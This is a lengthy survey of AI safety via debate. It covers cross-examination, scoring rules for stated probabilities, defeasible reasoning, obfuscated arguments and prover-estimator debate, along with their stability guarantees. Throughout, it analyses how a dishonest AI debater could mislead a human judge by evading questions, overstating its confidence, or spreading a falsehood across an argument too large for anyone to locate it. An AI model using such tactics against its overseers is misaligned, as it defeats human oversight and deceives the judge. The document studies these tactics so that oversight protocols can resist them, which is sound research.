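Cross-examination avoids this by questioning a copy of the defender saved at the start. Barnes and colleagues consider a defender whose copies, when asked for any bit of any state, give one answer more than half the time. These majority answers form a complete record of the computation, although nobody has written it down. The challenger can hold the defender to this record and trace the error to a single wrong step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

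If the defender then gives the bits from the record, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If it changes any of them, the challenger asks the original copy for a changed bit several times and shows the judge an answer that contradicts the defender.

But the challenger has to know the record to follow the error through it, and can't ask for every bit. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of each other and each knows everything the other knows. One reader objected that two copies given different puzzles would each concentrate on its own puzzle. A reply suggested that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so that the same model would in effect be consulted twice. How well this would work was uncertain.

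The case is even less complete for ordinary concepts. Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination would also handle ambiguity that one question can't resolve, but they call this argument "hand-wavy." They reason that the defender must either answer consistently, which lets the challenger find the flaw, or contradict itself, which the challenger should somehow be able to show.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

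The computation also explains a theoretical claim about cross-examination. Ordinary debate can settle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, with no limit on time. It can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can find the best play in any debate by trying one line of play after another, using only about as much memory as the transcript. The transcript can't be longer than the judge can read.

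Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. For a question 100 symbols long, the proof could be around 2^100 symbols long and take about as many steps to check. Saved copies of a debater can answer questions about any part of such a proof, so nobody has to write the whole proof into the transcript. One reader found the document setting out the theorem hard to parse and asked for a statement of it in standard terms.

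Later work repeats the result. The blog post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* lists debate with cross-examination under NEXP, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Barnes and Christiano with the extension. An earlier post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, treats such entries as minimums, so a method could be more powerful than its entry suggests.

This result has limited practical value because it is about optimal play and, as Barnes and Christiano acknowledge, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. They say that if debaters can do only polynomial-time computations, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These conclusions have a proof short enough for a judge to check in polynomial time, using random numbers and accepting a small risk of error. MA is probably much smaller than NEXP.

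Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a smaller but more practical benefit from cross-examination in doubly-efficient debate. Cross-examination stops the judge's work from growing with the size of the machine's memory. The work then depends on the length of a single question to a human and grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

### Evasion and instability

A saved copy can refuse to choose a meaning. Asked whether displacement includes the air, it might say neither description is right. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the challenger could then rephrase the question and, if the copy remained evasive, show the judge that it was being unhelpful. A defender who won't say whether a claim is true also shouldn't be able to rely on it later, because the challenger can quote the refusal. But Barnes and colleagues thought a dishonest strategy that mixed evasion with inconsistency might still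 defeat the rule.

It is hard to punish evasion without also punishing honest debaters. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' write-up gives the example of whether viruses are alive. People have largely dealt with that question by understanding the complications and no longer demanding a yes or no answer. An honest debater might reasonably refuse to answer such a question, and a judge who doesn't know the subject could struggle to tell this from evasion.

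Cross-examination may also make training unstable. A dishonest defender does better if its answers match those of its saved copies, because a mismatch looks like a lie. It also does better if the challenger can't predict those answers, because a challenger that can predict them can choose the right target. These aims conflict because the challenger is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game had no equilibrium, which would be a pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing only its own.

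Their simplified example is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they can't coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, its opponents can predict this and play paper. If its players choose at random instead, they match only a third of the time.

More generally, whatever one team plans, the other can do better than break even by agreeing on a single move. If the first team's players always match by playing the same move, one of the three moves always beats them. Otherwise, they sometimes fail to match, and the second team wins. When they do match, at least one of the three moves does no worse than break even on average. An equilibrium would therefore require both teams to come out ahead, which is impossible. This assumes that teammates can change their plan together. If only one player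 could change at a time, everyone playing rock would be an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would lose the game for their team.

Debaters in training might likewise keep adapting to each other without settling on honest play. Barnes and colleagues also worried that cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to delay or confuse a debate until it ended in a draw.

### Evidence so far

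The evidence that cross-examination works in practice comes from OpenAI's debates between people. Barnes and colleagues report that it "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but they don't compare judges' accuracy with and without it. Since these debates relied on human substitutes for saved copies, they also couldn't show how AI debaters would behave when training rewards them for exploiting the rule.

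I found no tests of cross-examination with language models from 2025 or 2026. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that early debate experiments focused on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, with a judge who could see only short, verified quotations from the text. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists cross-examination as an alternative debate protocol in its research agenda on complexity theory. A useful experiment would have the same model defend ambiguous arguments with and without saved copies of itself. It would measure how often the judge accepts a false conclusion and how often an honest defender loses because its copies disagree.

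## When subclaims support a claim without guaranteeing it

Cross-examination can settle what a subclaim means, but even a true subclaim may only make its parent claim likely. If a witness says she saw John in London this morning, he was probably there, though she may have seen someone who looks like him. Most arguments outside mathematics are like this. A challenger who could win by pointing out that the conclusion might still be false would win nearly every debate, so the debaters have to argue about how strongly the subclaims support the conclusion.

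### How doubt builds up along a chain

Suppose an argument has five steps, each 95% reliable and independent of the others, and the conclusion needs all five. The probability that they all hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, even though no single step looks weak. With 14 such steps, at least one is probably wrong. For a five-step argument to be 95% reliable, each step has to be about 99% reliable.

Separate lines of argument have the opposite effect. If three independent arguments each have a 77% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. But if the defender lists all three as subclaims, the challenger can win by refuting any one of them, even though there is a 95% chance that at least one of the other two is sound. The defender should claim only that at least one of the three is sound.

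Honest arguments can need many steps. Barnes and Christiano drew partial argument trees for the honest answers to two of their physics problems, and one had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. If a conclusion needs 30 independent claims and each is 99% reliable, the chance that they all hold is 74%. They also think that experts can often be justified in having 90% confidence in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson can check step by step and that justifies the same confidence. The expert may rely on experience, while the written argument needs more steps, each of which adds some doubt.

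Treating every very likely subclaim as true can lead to a false conclusion, as the lottery paradox shows. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9999% likely to lose. But if we treat "this ticket will lose" as true for every ticket, it follows that no ticket will win, which is false.

Discussing the paradox in *Justification and Defeat* (1994), the philosopher John Pollock concluded that nobody is justified in believing that a particular ticket will lose, only that it is very unlikely to win. Someone who really believed that a ticket would lose would refuse to buy it whatever the prize. But a one-dollar ticket for a billion-dollar prize is worth a thousand dollars on average. Debaters therefore have to keep track of the small doubts.

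### Rebutting and undercutting

Pollock calls a reason conclusive if it logically entails its conclusion, and prima facie if it only creates a presumption in favour of the conclusion. New information can defeat a prima facie reason in two ways. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the prima facie reason and the conclusion.

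In Pollock's example, an object looks red, so it is presumably red. Then you learn that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they aren't. The object still looks red, and you have no reason to think it is some other colour, but you can no longer infer that it is red from how it looks.

Suppose 20% of the objects in a warehouse are red, and in white light 99% of the red objects and 1% of the others look red. An object that looks red in white light is then about 96% likely to be red. If the light is red and makes everything look red, the probability returns to 20%, its value before anyone looked. A label describing the object as blue, by contrast, would be a rebutting defeater, and in red light it could push the probability below 20%.

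Defeat can also be partial. If the light makes only half of the other objects look red, an object that looks red is about 33% likely to be red. The philosopher Matthew McGrath counts both a reduction in support and a complete loss of support as defeat.

Scott Sturgeon disputes Pollock's account of undercutting. He argues that an undercutting defeater works only together with a belief about what the original belief is based on, whereas a rebutting defeater works by itself. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (Casullo 2018) defends Pollock against this argument. The disagreement makes little difference in recursive debate, because the defender has to state what the parent claim is based on.

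### Three ways to attack an argument

ASPIC+ is a formal framework for building arguments and working out which ones survive attack. It has two kinds of inference rule. The premises of a strict rule guarantee its conclusion, while the premises of a defeasible rule only create a presumption in favour of it.

The tutorial *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* uses an argument about where John was one morning to explain the possible attacks. John was in Holland Park, which is in London, so he was in London. But Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at around the same time.

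- *Undermining* denies an uncertain premise. Jan's statement is a reason to doubt the premise that John was in Holland Park.
- *Rebutting* denies the conclusion of a defeasible inference. If the person making the argument adds that they saw John while jogging in Holland Park, John's being there becomes a conclusion from what they saw. Jan's statement now rebuts that conclusion.
- *Undercutting* denies that a defeasible rule applies. Witnesses usually tell the truth, but John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park that morning, and Jan is his friend. Jan therefore has a reason to lie. This doesn't show that John was not in Amsterdam, but it removes the reason to think he was.

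Users of ASPIC+ can rank arguments by strength. An undermining or rebutting attack then fails if it is weaker than the argument it targets, but an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of the ranking.

One way to rank arguments is by their weakest link. Suppose someone was born in Scotland and loves fitness. Their birthplace suggests that they are Scottish and so like whisky, but their love of fitness suggests that they don't. If the weakest link in either argument is the evidence about their birth and nationality, the fitness argument wins. But this ranking ignores the number of links. An argument with five steps that are each 95% likely to hold ranks the same as an argument with one such step, although multiplying the probabilities gives 77% for the five. In a long debate, a weakest-link ranking would miss most of the accumulated doubt.

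#### Why nobody can undercut a strict inference

The inference from "John is in Holland Park" and "Holland Park is in London" to "John is in London" is strict. It can't be undercut, because there is no situation in which both premises are true but don't establish the conclusion. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt one of the premises.

ASPIC+ also forbids rebutting the conclusion of a strict inference, partly to keep the accepted conclusions consistent. Suppose a man wears a ring, so he is presumably married, and goes to a lot of parties, so he is presumably a bachelor. By definition, a married man is not a bachelor. If people could rebut strict conclusions, ASPIC+ could accept both "married" and "bachelor" while rejecting "not a bachelor" and "not married", which follow from them. The ban moves the conflict back to the defeasible inferences from the ring and the parties.

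Users of ASPIC+ decide which rules are strict before the argument starts, but debaters may disagree about this. The defender who counts the prime 11 twice presents the addition as a strict inference, and the challenger replies that it is invalid. The challenger is disputing the inference, but this isn't undercutting in ASPIC+ terms, because the challenger denies that the rule should be in the system. If the inference really is strict, the challenger can dispute only the premises.

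Adding a premise that everything is normal, such as "Jan has no special reason to lie", can also turn undercutting into a premise dispute. The ASPIC+ tutorial describes the objection that an ordinary conditional also implies its contrapositive. If "a man usually has no beard" were such a conditional, it would follow that anyone with a beard usually isn't a man, and adding "if everything is normal" doesn't solve the problem. This probably matters less in a debate, where the premise only has to give the debaters something to dispute.

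#### The same attacks in a debate

| Attack | Against "it looks red, so it is red" | Move in recursive debate |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | It doesn't look red | Premise dispute |
| Undercutting | The light is red | Inference dispute |
| Rebutting | The label says it is blue | A case for the opposite answer, if the rules allow one |

Rebutting fits least well. A challenger with evidence against a subclaim can start a premise dispute, whether or not the defender could support that subclaim further. But evidence against the parent claim may not count against anything on the defender's list. The wording of the implication claim determines whether the challenger can use the label on the object. "Its looking red makes it likely to be red" can be true even if the label says blue. If the defender instead claims "Given that it looks red and everything else we know, it is likely to be red", the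 challenger can bring in the label.

Demircioglu (2021) describes defeat in terms of whether a person's total evidence supports a claim, which suggests using the broader wording, but that wording gives the judge more to weigh. Rebutting is easier under OpenAI's 2020 rules because both debaters build their own arguments, but it leads to the kind of weighing that Barnes and colleagues wanted to spare the judge.

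The two sides may also be equally strong. Pollock imagines two equally reliable friends, one who says it is raining and one who says it is sunny. He thinks the only reasonable response is to believe neither. Picking at random may be fine when choosing between two picnic sites, but not when a doctor has equally good evidence for two diseases and treating the wrong one would make the patient much worse. A judge who has to name a winner can't withhold judgment, but debaters who state probabilities can say 50%.

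### Scoring probabilities

In Barnes and Christiano's later protocol, the debaters argue about which answer is better instead of which claim is true, and their answers can include probabilities. This creates a problem if the debater with the better answer simply wins.

Suppose an honest debater correctly says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. In the 98% of cases where the claim turns out to be true, the dishonest debater looks better because it gave the higher probability. Training that rewards the number of wins therefore teaches debaters to overstate their confidence.

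Barnes and Christiano's solution is a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get their best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. Their rule measures, informally, how much evidence there is for one debater over the other. A simple rule of this kind gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. In the example, the dishonest debater's average advantage is

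0.98 × ln(0.9999 / 0.98) + 0.02 × ln(0.0001 / 0.02) ≈ 0.020 − 0.106 = −0.086.

The dishonest debater still scores higher in 98% of debates, but only by 0.02 points. In the other 2%, it scores about 5.3 points lower because it had treated what happened as almost impossible. This works only if training maximises the average score.

The penalty is rare, however. Across 50 independent debates like this one, the claim has a 36% chance of being true every time, in which case overconfidence looks like the better strategy throughout. Someone also has to decide whether the claim was true. If the judge does, the rule rewards debaters for predicting the judge's verdict, which encourages honesty only if the judge is accurate enough.

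#### Claims that depend on each other

Scoring each claim separately can still go wrong when the claims are related. If an honest debater knows that *A* and *B* can't both be true but gives each a probability of 50%, a judge who treats them as independent will calculate a 25% chance that both are true.

Barnes and Christiano prevent this with a rule that debaters take the questioner's earlier answers as given. With *A* assumed, the honest debater's probability for *B* is zero, so the chance of both is 0.5 × 0 = 0. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the debater would be safer saying 0.1% than zero, because the penalty for ruling out something that turns out to be true is infinite.

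If earlier answers are taken as given, the five-step argument also doesn't have to assume that its steps are independent. If each step has a 95% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold is about 77%.

### Is a graded inference ever plainly wrong?

Recursive debate seems to lose much of its usefulness when subclaims support a claim without guaranteeing it. A judge can see that counting 11 twice is a mistake, but may have no way to tell who is right if the defender says the subclaims make the conclusion 90% likely and the challenger says 80%.

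Recursion can even make the error harder to see. In the prime-counting debate, the count stays one too high all the way down to the leaf. When the claims are probabilities, the defender can instead spread its exaggeration over many steps. Suppose a conclusion depends on 30 steps, and the defender gives each a 99.8% chance of holding given the earlier ones, which makes the chance that all 30 hold 94%. The honest challenger thinks each has a 99% chance, which makes it 74%. They disagree by 20 percentage points about the whole argument but by less than one point about any step.

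Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem in their honest argument trees, where the largest disagreement about a leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident for the honest debater to win at a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. The logarithmic rule gives a similar threshold. When the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the honest debater has the better expected score only if the judge thinks the claim is at least 98.9% likely.

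#### Finding something definite to dispute

The best reply is that an undercutting defeater can turn a question of degree into a question of fact. If the debaters disagree about whether an object that looks red is 96% or 80% likely to be red, the challenger can claim that the light is red. The judge can check the lamp, and the answer makes a large difference to the conclusion. Similarly, a challenger who thinks a witness is less reliable than the defender claims should look for a reason why this particular witness might be lying.

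An inference can be weak even when nothing has gone wrong. If a pollster picks 12 people in a city at random and all of them answer honestly, their answers are still weak evidence about the other residents. The challenger can object only that the sample is small.

The defender can help by stating how strong the support is supposed to be. Although support is a matter of degree, "These answers make it at least 90% likely that most residents support the plan" is either true or false. This gives the judge a clear question unless the actual likelihood is close to 90%. Even if every step in a chain meets the standard, the conclusion may not. Five steps that each meet a 95% standard can give a conclusion that is only 77% likely.

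The turn-by-turn scoring in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* is another way to get clear verdicts. In the post's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. One AI system suggests a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work so that everyone there will like the person. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The second concedes.

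The reply about the friend undercuts the argument. The person may still have to move, but this is no longer much of a reason against buying a kitten. The judge can see this without assigning any probabilities. However, under these rules a debater gets no points for a reply that only weakens an argument. A challenger who correctly lowers the defender's 94% to 74% may get none, because the conclusion is still likely.

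Scoring rules avoid this problem because they don't need a decisive reply. They reward the more accurate probability on average, even when the difference is small. But in the example with 30 steps, the honest challenger's average advantage at a leaf is only about 0.008 points, even if the judge always learns whether the step held. Distinguishing an advantage that small from luck could take more than a thousand debates, and no number of debates will help if the judge consistently overrates such steps by a percentage point.

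These replies work best when a weak inference has an identifiable cause. They are much less convincing for long arguments where every step must hold and each is slightly doubtful. The guarantees for newer protocols from Brown-Cohen and colleagues and from Li and colleagues therefore cover only stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the final answer.

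## When neither debater can find the fault

Sometimes both debaters know that a conclusion is false, so they know that the argument for it contains a false statement, but neither can say which one. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated. They ran into the problem in their physics debates, and letting the challenger dispute inferences doesn't solve it.

### One false statement in 1,024

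In the formal example, the defender supports a false claim *F* with *A*, which is 50% likely, and "*A* implies *F*", so exactly one of the two is false. Neither debater knows which. For example, *A* might be about one binary digit of a prime factor of a number too large for either of them to factor.

The challenger picks one, and the defender has to support it. Repeating the same trick would be risky. If the challenger picked *A* and *A* happened to be true, a defender who supported it with some unrelated *B* and "*B* implies *A*" would have put a false statement on the list whenever *B* was false. So from the second level on, the defender supports any claim *Q* with a different pair, where *B* is a new statement that is 50% likely:

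- *B* implies *Q*.
- (*B* implies *Q*) implies *Q*.

| *Q* | *B* | *B* implies *Q* | (*B* implies *Q*) implies *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | True | True |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

Both statements have *Q* as their conclusion, so both are true if *Q* is true. If *Q* is false, each statement is false exactly when its condition is true. The first statement's condition is *B*, and the second's is "*B* implies *Q*", which is true when *B* is false.

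A true claim therefore has two true statements beneath it, and a false claim has one true and one false. Since the first level contains exactly one false statement, so does every level below it. Level *k* has 2 to the power *k* statements, and each is equally likely to be the false one. A challenger who guesses reaches the false statement in one of every 4 debates at the second level and one of every 1,024 at the tenth. In the other 1,023 debates at the tenth level, the defender defends a true statement.

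### Every inference is valid

The step from *A* and "*A* implies *F*" to *F* is modus ponens, one of the simplest rules of logic. The pair for *Q* uses the same rule, with "*B* implies *Q*" in place of *A*. If the protocol requires an implication claim, the defender can add a true one at every level, whether "implies" means material implication or derivability. A challenger who disputes it rightly loses, and even a perfect judge of inferences would approve every step.

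The falsehood is always in one of the listed statements. From the second level on, that statement is a conditional, such as "*B* implies *A*". It looks like an inference, but the defender has offered it as a premise. Requiring valid decompositions therefore doesn't protect against obfuscated arguments.

The formal example isn't a complete strategy for winning, because a judge can't verify a leaf about *B* any more easily than the debaters can. Barnes and Christiano's other example, about the 617-digit number RSA-2048, has leaves that a judge can check. RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes, and a fast test shows that it isn't prime without revealing the factors.

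A dishonest defender claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Any composite number has a prime factor no greater than its square root, and RSA-2048 has exactly one. So the defender splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The ranges don't overlap or leave a gap, so the inference is sound, but one of the subclaims is false. Each round halves the range until one candidate is left, which the judge can check with one division. But there are about 2^1024 candidates, so a challenger who guesses has almost no chance of ending at the factor. A challenger who always knew which half to pick would have factored the number.

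The honest debater can offer an argument too. It can say that a certain primality test labels RSA-2048 as composite, and prove that the test never labels a prime as composite. The dishonest debater then replies that some step of the proof must be wrong, though it can't say which. The judge has now heard the same complaint about both arguments. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument, and almost any step will be correct in the dishonest one.

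Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. The honest debater might be able to convince the judge that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake counts in the proof's favour.

### Obfuscation in physics

The researchers were more worried about physics, where, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of the argument tree, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without looking at every statement.

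In their recipe, the defender picks a subclaim that is probably true if the defender's answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that wrongly assuming it would support the answer. The defender argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then does the same for whichever statement the challenger picks. After enough rounds, the defender is either defending something true or has been allowed to assume so many falsehoods that the false answer is easy to support.

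An expert can know the right answer and still be unable to find the mistake in an argument for a wrong one. Suppose the argument consists of thirty statements about the pressures and forces on an iceberg. Someone who knows that floating ice displaces its own weight of water can see that the answer is wrong by a shorter argument that uses none of those statements, so they may not know which one is false.

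The evidence for this is a handful of arguments by one small group. A reader asked whether the group had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and Barnes said they hadn't done so systematically. The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but worried that the expert might only be able to say that approaching a problem this way tends to get messy. That impression comes from working through many problems, and a judge can't check it step by step.

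Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw it had. For the search to work, the argument must be either small enough to search or robust enough that it reaches a false conclusion only when many of its statements are false.

### Stating probabilities instead of choosing a target

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol for robust arguments in which nobody has to know where the fault is. The defender is called the prover, and an estimator replaces the challenger. The debate goes like this:

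1. The defender answers the original question yes or no. The estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer at random with that probability, and the defender gets a small reward if the draw matches its own answer.
2. The defender breaks the claim into subclaims and says whether the estimator's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false.
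4. The protocol draws one combination at random from this distribution. A fixed program, *M_D*, computes from it whether the parent claim is true.
5. On average, the defender gains if *M_D*'s results differ from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the defender predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction. Whatever one side gains, the other loses.
6. The defender picks a subclaim for the next round, and the estimator has to stand by its probability for that subclaim. At the leaf, the judge's ruling replaces the result from *M_D*.

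Under these rules, obfuscation no longer gives a debater an advantage. In the formal example, the estimator correctly gives *F* a probability of 0%. It gives a 50% probability to "*A*" being true and "*A* implies *F*" being false, and 50% to the reverse. *M_D* requires both to be true here, so it always returns "false", which matches the 0% estimate for *F*.

The defender now picks *A*, which has a probability of 50%. For the two statements beneath *A*, the estimator gives a 50% chance that both are true and a 25% chance each of being the only false one. *M_D* returns "true" half the time, which again matches, and each statement has a 75% chance of being true. After ten levels, the estimator's probability for whichever statement the defender has reached is 1,023 in 1,024. A defender who says this is too low gains 1/1,024 of a point in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 of a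 point in the other, for an average of zero.

The estimator has to give joint probabilities because the statements depend on each other. Two separate estimates of 50% wouldn't show that *A* and "*A* implies *F*" can't both be true.

### Stability

The estimator can be dishonest too. To deny a true claim, it can slightly lower its probability estimate for every subclaim, so that no single one looks far off. The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the parent claim.

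Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most *ε*. The decomposition is *ρ*-stable if *M_D* then gives the wrong answer for the parent with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, however the estimator combines its errors. The smallest *ρ* that satisfies this is the decomposition's sensitivity. Li and colleagues use the full name, fractional block sensitivity, a term from research on how many queries an algorithm needs to make.

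They illustrate it with a majority vote among published papers. Suppose 60 of 90 papers support a claim, so at least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, 3 of the 60 are wrong on average, so 15 or more can be wrong at most 3/15 of the time, or 20%. The estimator can reach that limit by assigning a 20% chance to some random group of 15 papers being wrong. The error for the parent is then four times the error for each paper, so the sensitivity is 4.

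A narrow majority is much more fragile. In Li and colleagues' example, 50 of 99 papers support the claim, so an error in any one of those 50 overturns the result, and the sensitivity is 50.

The same is true when the parent claim needs every subclaim. Suppose all *q* subclaims are true, but the estimator gives each one a probability *ε* of being the only false one. Each estimate is off by only *ε*, but the estimator now gives the parent a probability *q* × *ε* of being false. This probability can't be any higher, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The sensitivity is therefore *q*. In an argument with 100 necessary steps, taking half a percentage point off each step can lower the conclusion from 100% to 50%.

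Arguing against a claim that depends on 100 steps is much safer than arguing for it. If one of the steps is false, the estimator can judge the conclusion true only by getting that step wrong, so the sensitivity is 1. An honest debater who knows which step is false therefore has a stable argument against the claim, whereas an argument for it is fragile even if the debater knows that every step is true.

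#### A correction to the definition

The 2025 definition of stability required the error about the parent claim to be smaller than the errors about the subclaims. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an estimator that is 90% sure of each subclaim should be 95% sure of the parent claim.

This works only if the errors are close to independent. Suppose a parent claim is true when at least two of its three subclaims are, and all three are in fact true. If the estimator assigns each subclaim an independent 10% chance of being false, the parent has a 2.8% chance of being false. But the estimator could instead assign each of the three pairs a 5% chance of being exactly the two subclaims that are false. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so it still has a 10% chance of being false, but the parent's chance rises to 15%.

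Even in the best case, the error about the parent can be as large as the errors about the subclaims, because the estimator can make all the errors that matter occur together. The original definition did not account for this because it covered only estimates that stayed accurate whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims were, while the protocol accepts any joint distribution. The July 2026 revision corrected the definition by limiting the error in each subclaim's overall probability and allowing the parent's error to be larger by a factor of *ρ*.

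### What each side can earn

The rewards grow by a factor of *ρ* in each round. Suppose *ρ* is 4, and the estimator's probability for a true claim is 80 percentage points too low. If its probabilities for the subclaims point to the truth, they contradict its earlier answer, and the defender collects a reward. To avoid this, the estimator must get at least one of those probabilities wrong by 20 points or more. In the next round, some estimate must be off by at least 5 points, and so on down to a leaf, where the judge's ruling exposes the remaining error. The error can shrink to a quarter each round, but the rewards quadruple, so the estimator gains nothing by delaying its exposure.

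Therefore, if an honest defender knows the answers to all its subclaims and has a stable decomposition with *d* levels, its average payoff is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. This guarantee is called completeness.

Soundness is the guarantee against dishonest defenders. For any strategy the defender uses, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff:

average payoff ≤ (share of questions answered correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*.

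Here *η* is an error term that the estimator can reduce with more computing power. If *η* is negligible, a defender who answers 70% of questions correctly gets at most 70% of what an honest defender is guaranteed. Soundness doesn't require the defender's argument to be stable, so a dishonest defender gains nothing by choosing a fragile one.

These payoffs are tiny. With *ρ* = 4 and six levels, the honest defender's minimum is 1/16,384, and *η* has to be even smaller. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, because *q* subclaims have 2 to the power *q* combinations of answers. Four subclaims have 16 combinations and 20 have more than a million, so a vote among 90 papers would be far too large for a single round.

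The soundness proof has another practical weakness. It constructs the estimator with a learning procedure that compares its probabilities with the true answers at every step. Nobody could run this procedure, because the true answers are what the debate is supposed to find. The proof shows that a reasonably small estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one about as good.

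Li and colleagues keep the stability requirement but drop the estimator. Their challenger calculates a weight for each subclaim from the structure of the argument, then picks a subclaim at random according to those weights. For the 60 supporting papers, the weights are equal. If the defender's claim about the majority is false, at least 15 of the 60 papers don't support it, so the challenger has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. The chance is at least 1/*ρ* at every level and at least 1/*ρ*^*d* for the whole debate.

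With six levels and a sensitivity of 4, the challenger would catch a false claim at least once in 4,096 debates on average. That rate is low, but a six-level tree with 90 subclaims under every claim has more than 500 billion leaves. The challenger never needs to know whether any particular subclaim is true. The guarantee also holds for every question, whereas soundness in prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while the estimator in prover-estimator debate has to adapt to a particular defender.

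### True claims without a stable argument

An honest defender can still lose if the only arguments for a true claim are fragile. Barnes made this point in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, where she said that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. Her problem was how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Rejecting both is always safe, but it doesn't tell them apart. She also noted that the 2025 definition excluded any proof in which every step has to be correct.

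The revised definition admits such proofs, but they require so much work that her objection still stands. With four necessary subclaims under every claim and six levels, the sensitivity is 4 at each level, which multiplies to 4^6, or 4,096. The tree has the same number of leaves, so recursion doesn't reduce the search at all for an argument like this.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking people questions. If the 4,096 leaves are all different questions, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 3,277 human judgments, even if it can see the whole tree and has an honest challenger to help. To get around this limit, a protocol would have to exploit the defender's limited computing power or use knowledge of how human judgment works internally. Li and colleagues think the second option is implausible because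 it would be like reading the source code for human judgment.

Barnes sees two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find an argument that is short and stable enough. She thinks the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The second is that someone might design a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, mathematicians can quickly tell whether a lemma about primality tests is correct, so they would probably notice a false one.

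Independent evidence is also the best-understood way to make an argument stable. If each human judgment has enough independent evidence behind it, majority votes produce a stable argument. Similarly, John von Neumann showed in 1956 that engineers could build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But the judge needs to know that the evidence is independent. Three newspapers that report the same event may all have copied one news agency, and checking each report separately wouldn't reveal this.

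Part of AISI's plan for using debate depends on the same question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Marie Buhl and three colleagues published in 2025, outlines how a developer might argue that debate has made an AI system safe. To show that training rewards the right behaviour, the argument requires debate, good human input, a guarantee that training has explored enough strategies, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. If prover-estimator debate is that solution, the case will cover only questions for which honest debaters can find stable arguments. Developers should at least be able to notice when honest debaters can't find them, because the defender's average payoff will stay below what an honest defender is guaranteed.

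### A trusted rule for the inference

Prover-estimator debate handles false premises that nobody can locate, but it assumes there are no bad inferences, meaning that *M_D* gives the right answer for the parent claim whenever it receives the right answers for the subclaims.

Suppose *M_D* accepted the argument that counts the prime 11 twice. The honest estimator gives a probability of 0% to "9 primes up to 20" and 100% to each of the two subclaims, since both are true. *M_D* returns "true", so the defender, which said that 0% was too low, gets the reward. The estimator loses even though all its probabilities were correct, and it has no way to object that the ranges overlap.

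The simplified version in Brown-Cohen and Irving's post has no fixed program, so the judge has to assess an inference in every round. The judge does this by deciding whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims are consistent with its probability for the parent.

Adding the implication claim as another subclaim might help when the defender is arguing that a claim is true. The parent would then count as true only if the implication claim and a majority of the 90 papers supported it. One error about the implication claim could overturn the result, so the sensitivity would rise from 4 to 5. Over six levels, the factor *ρ*^*d* would increase from 4,096 to 15,625. That is a large increase, but the debaters could then argue about the inference instead of relying on a rule that nobody can challenge.

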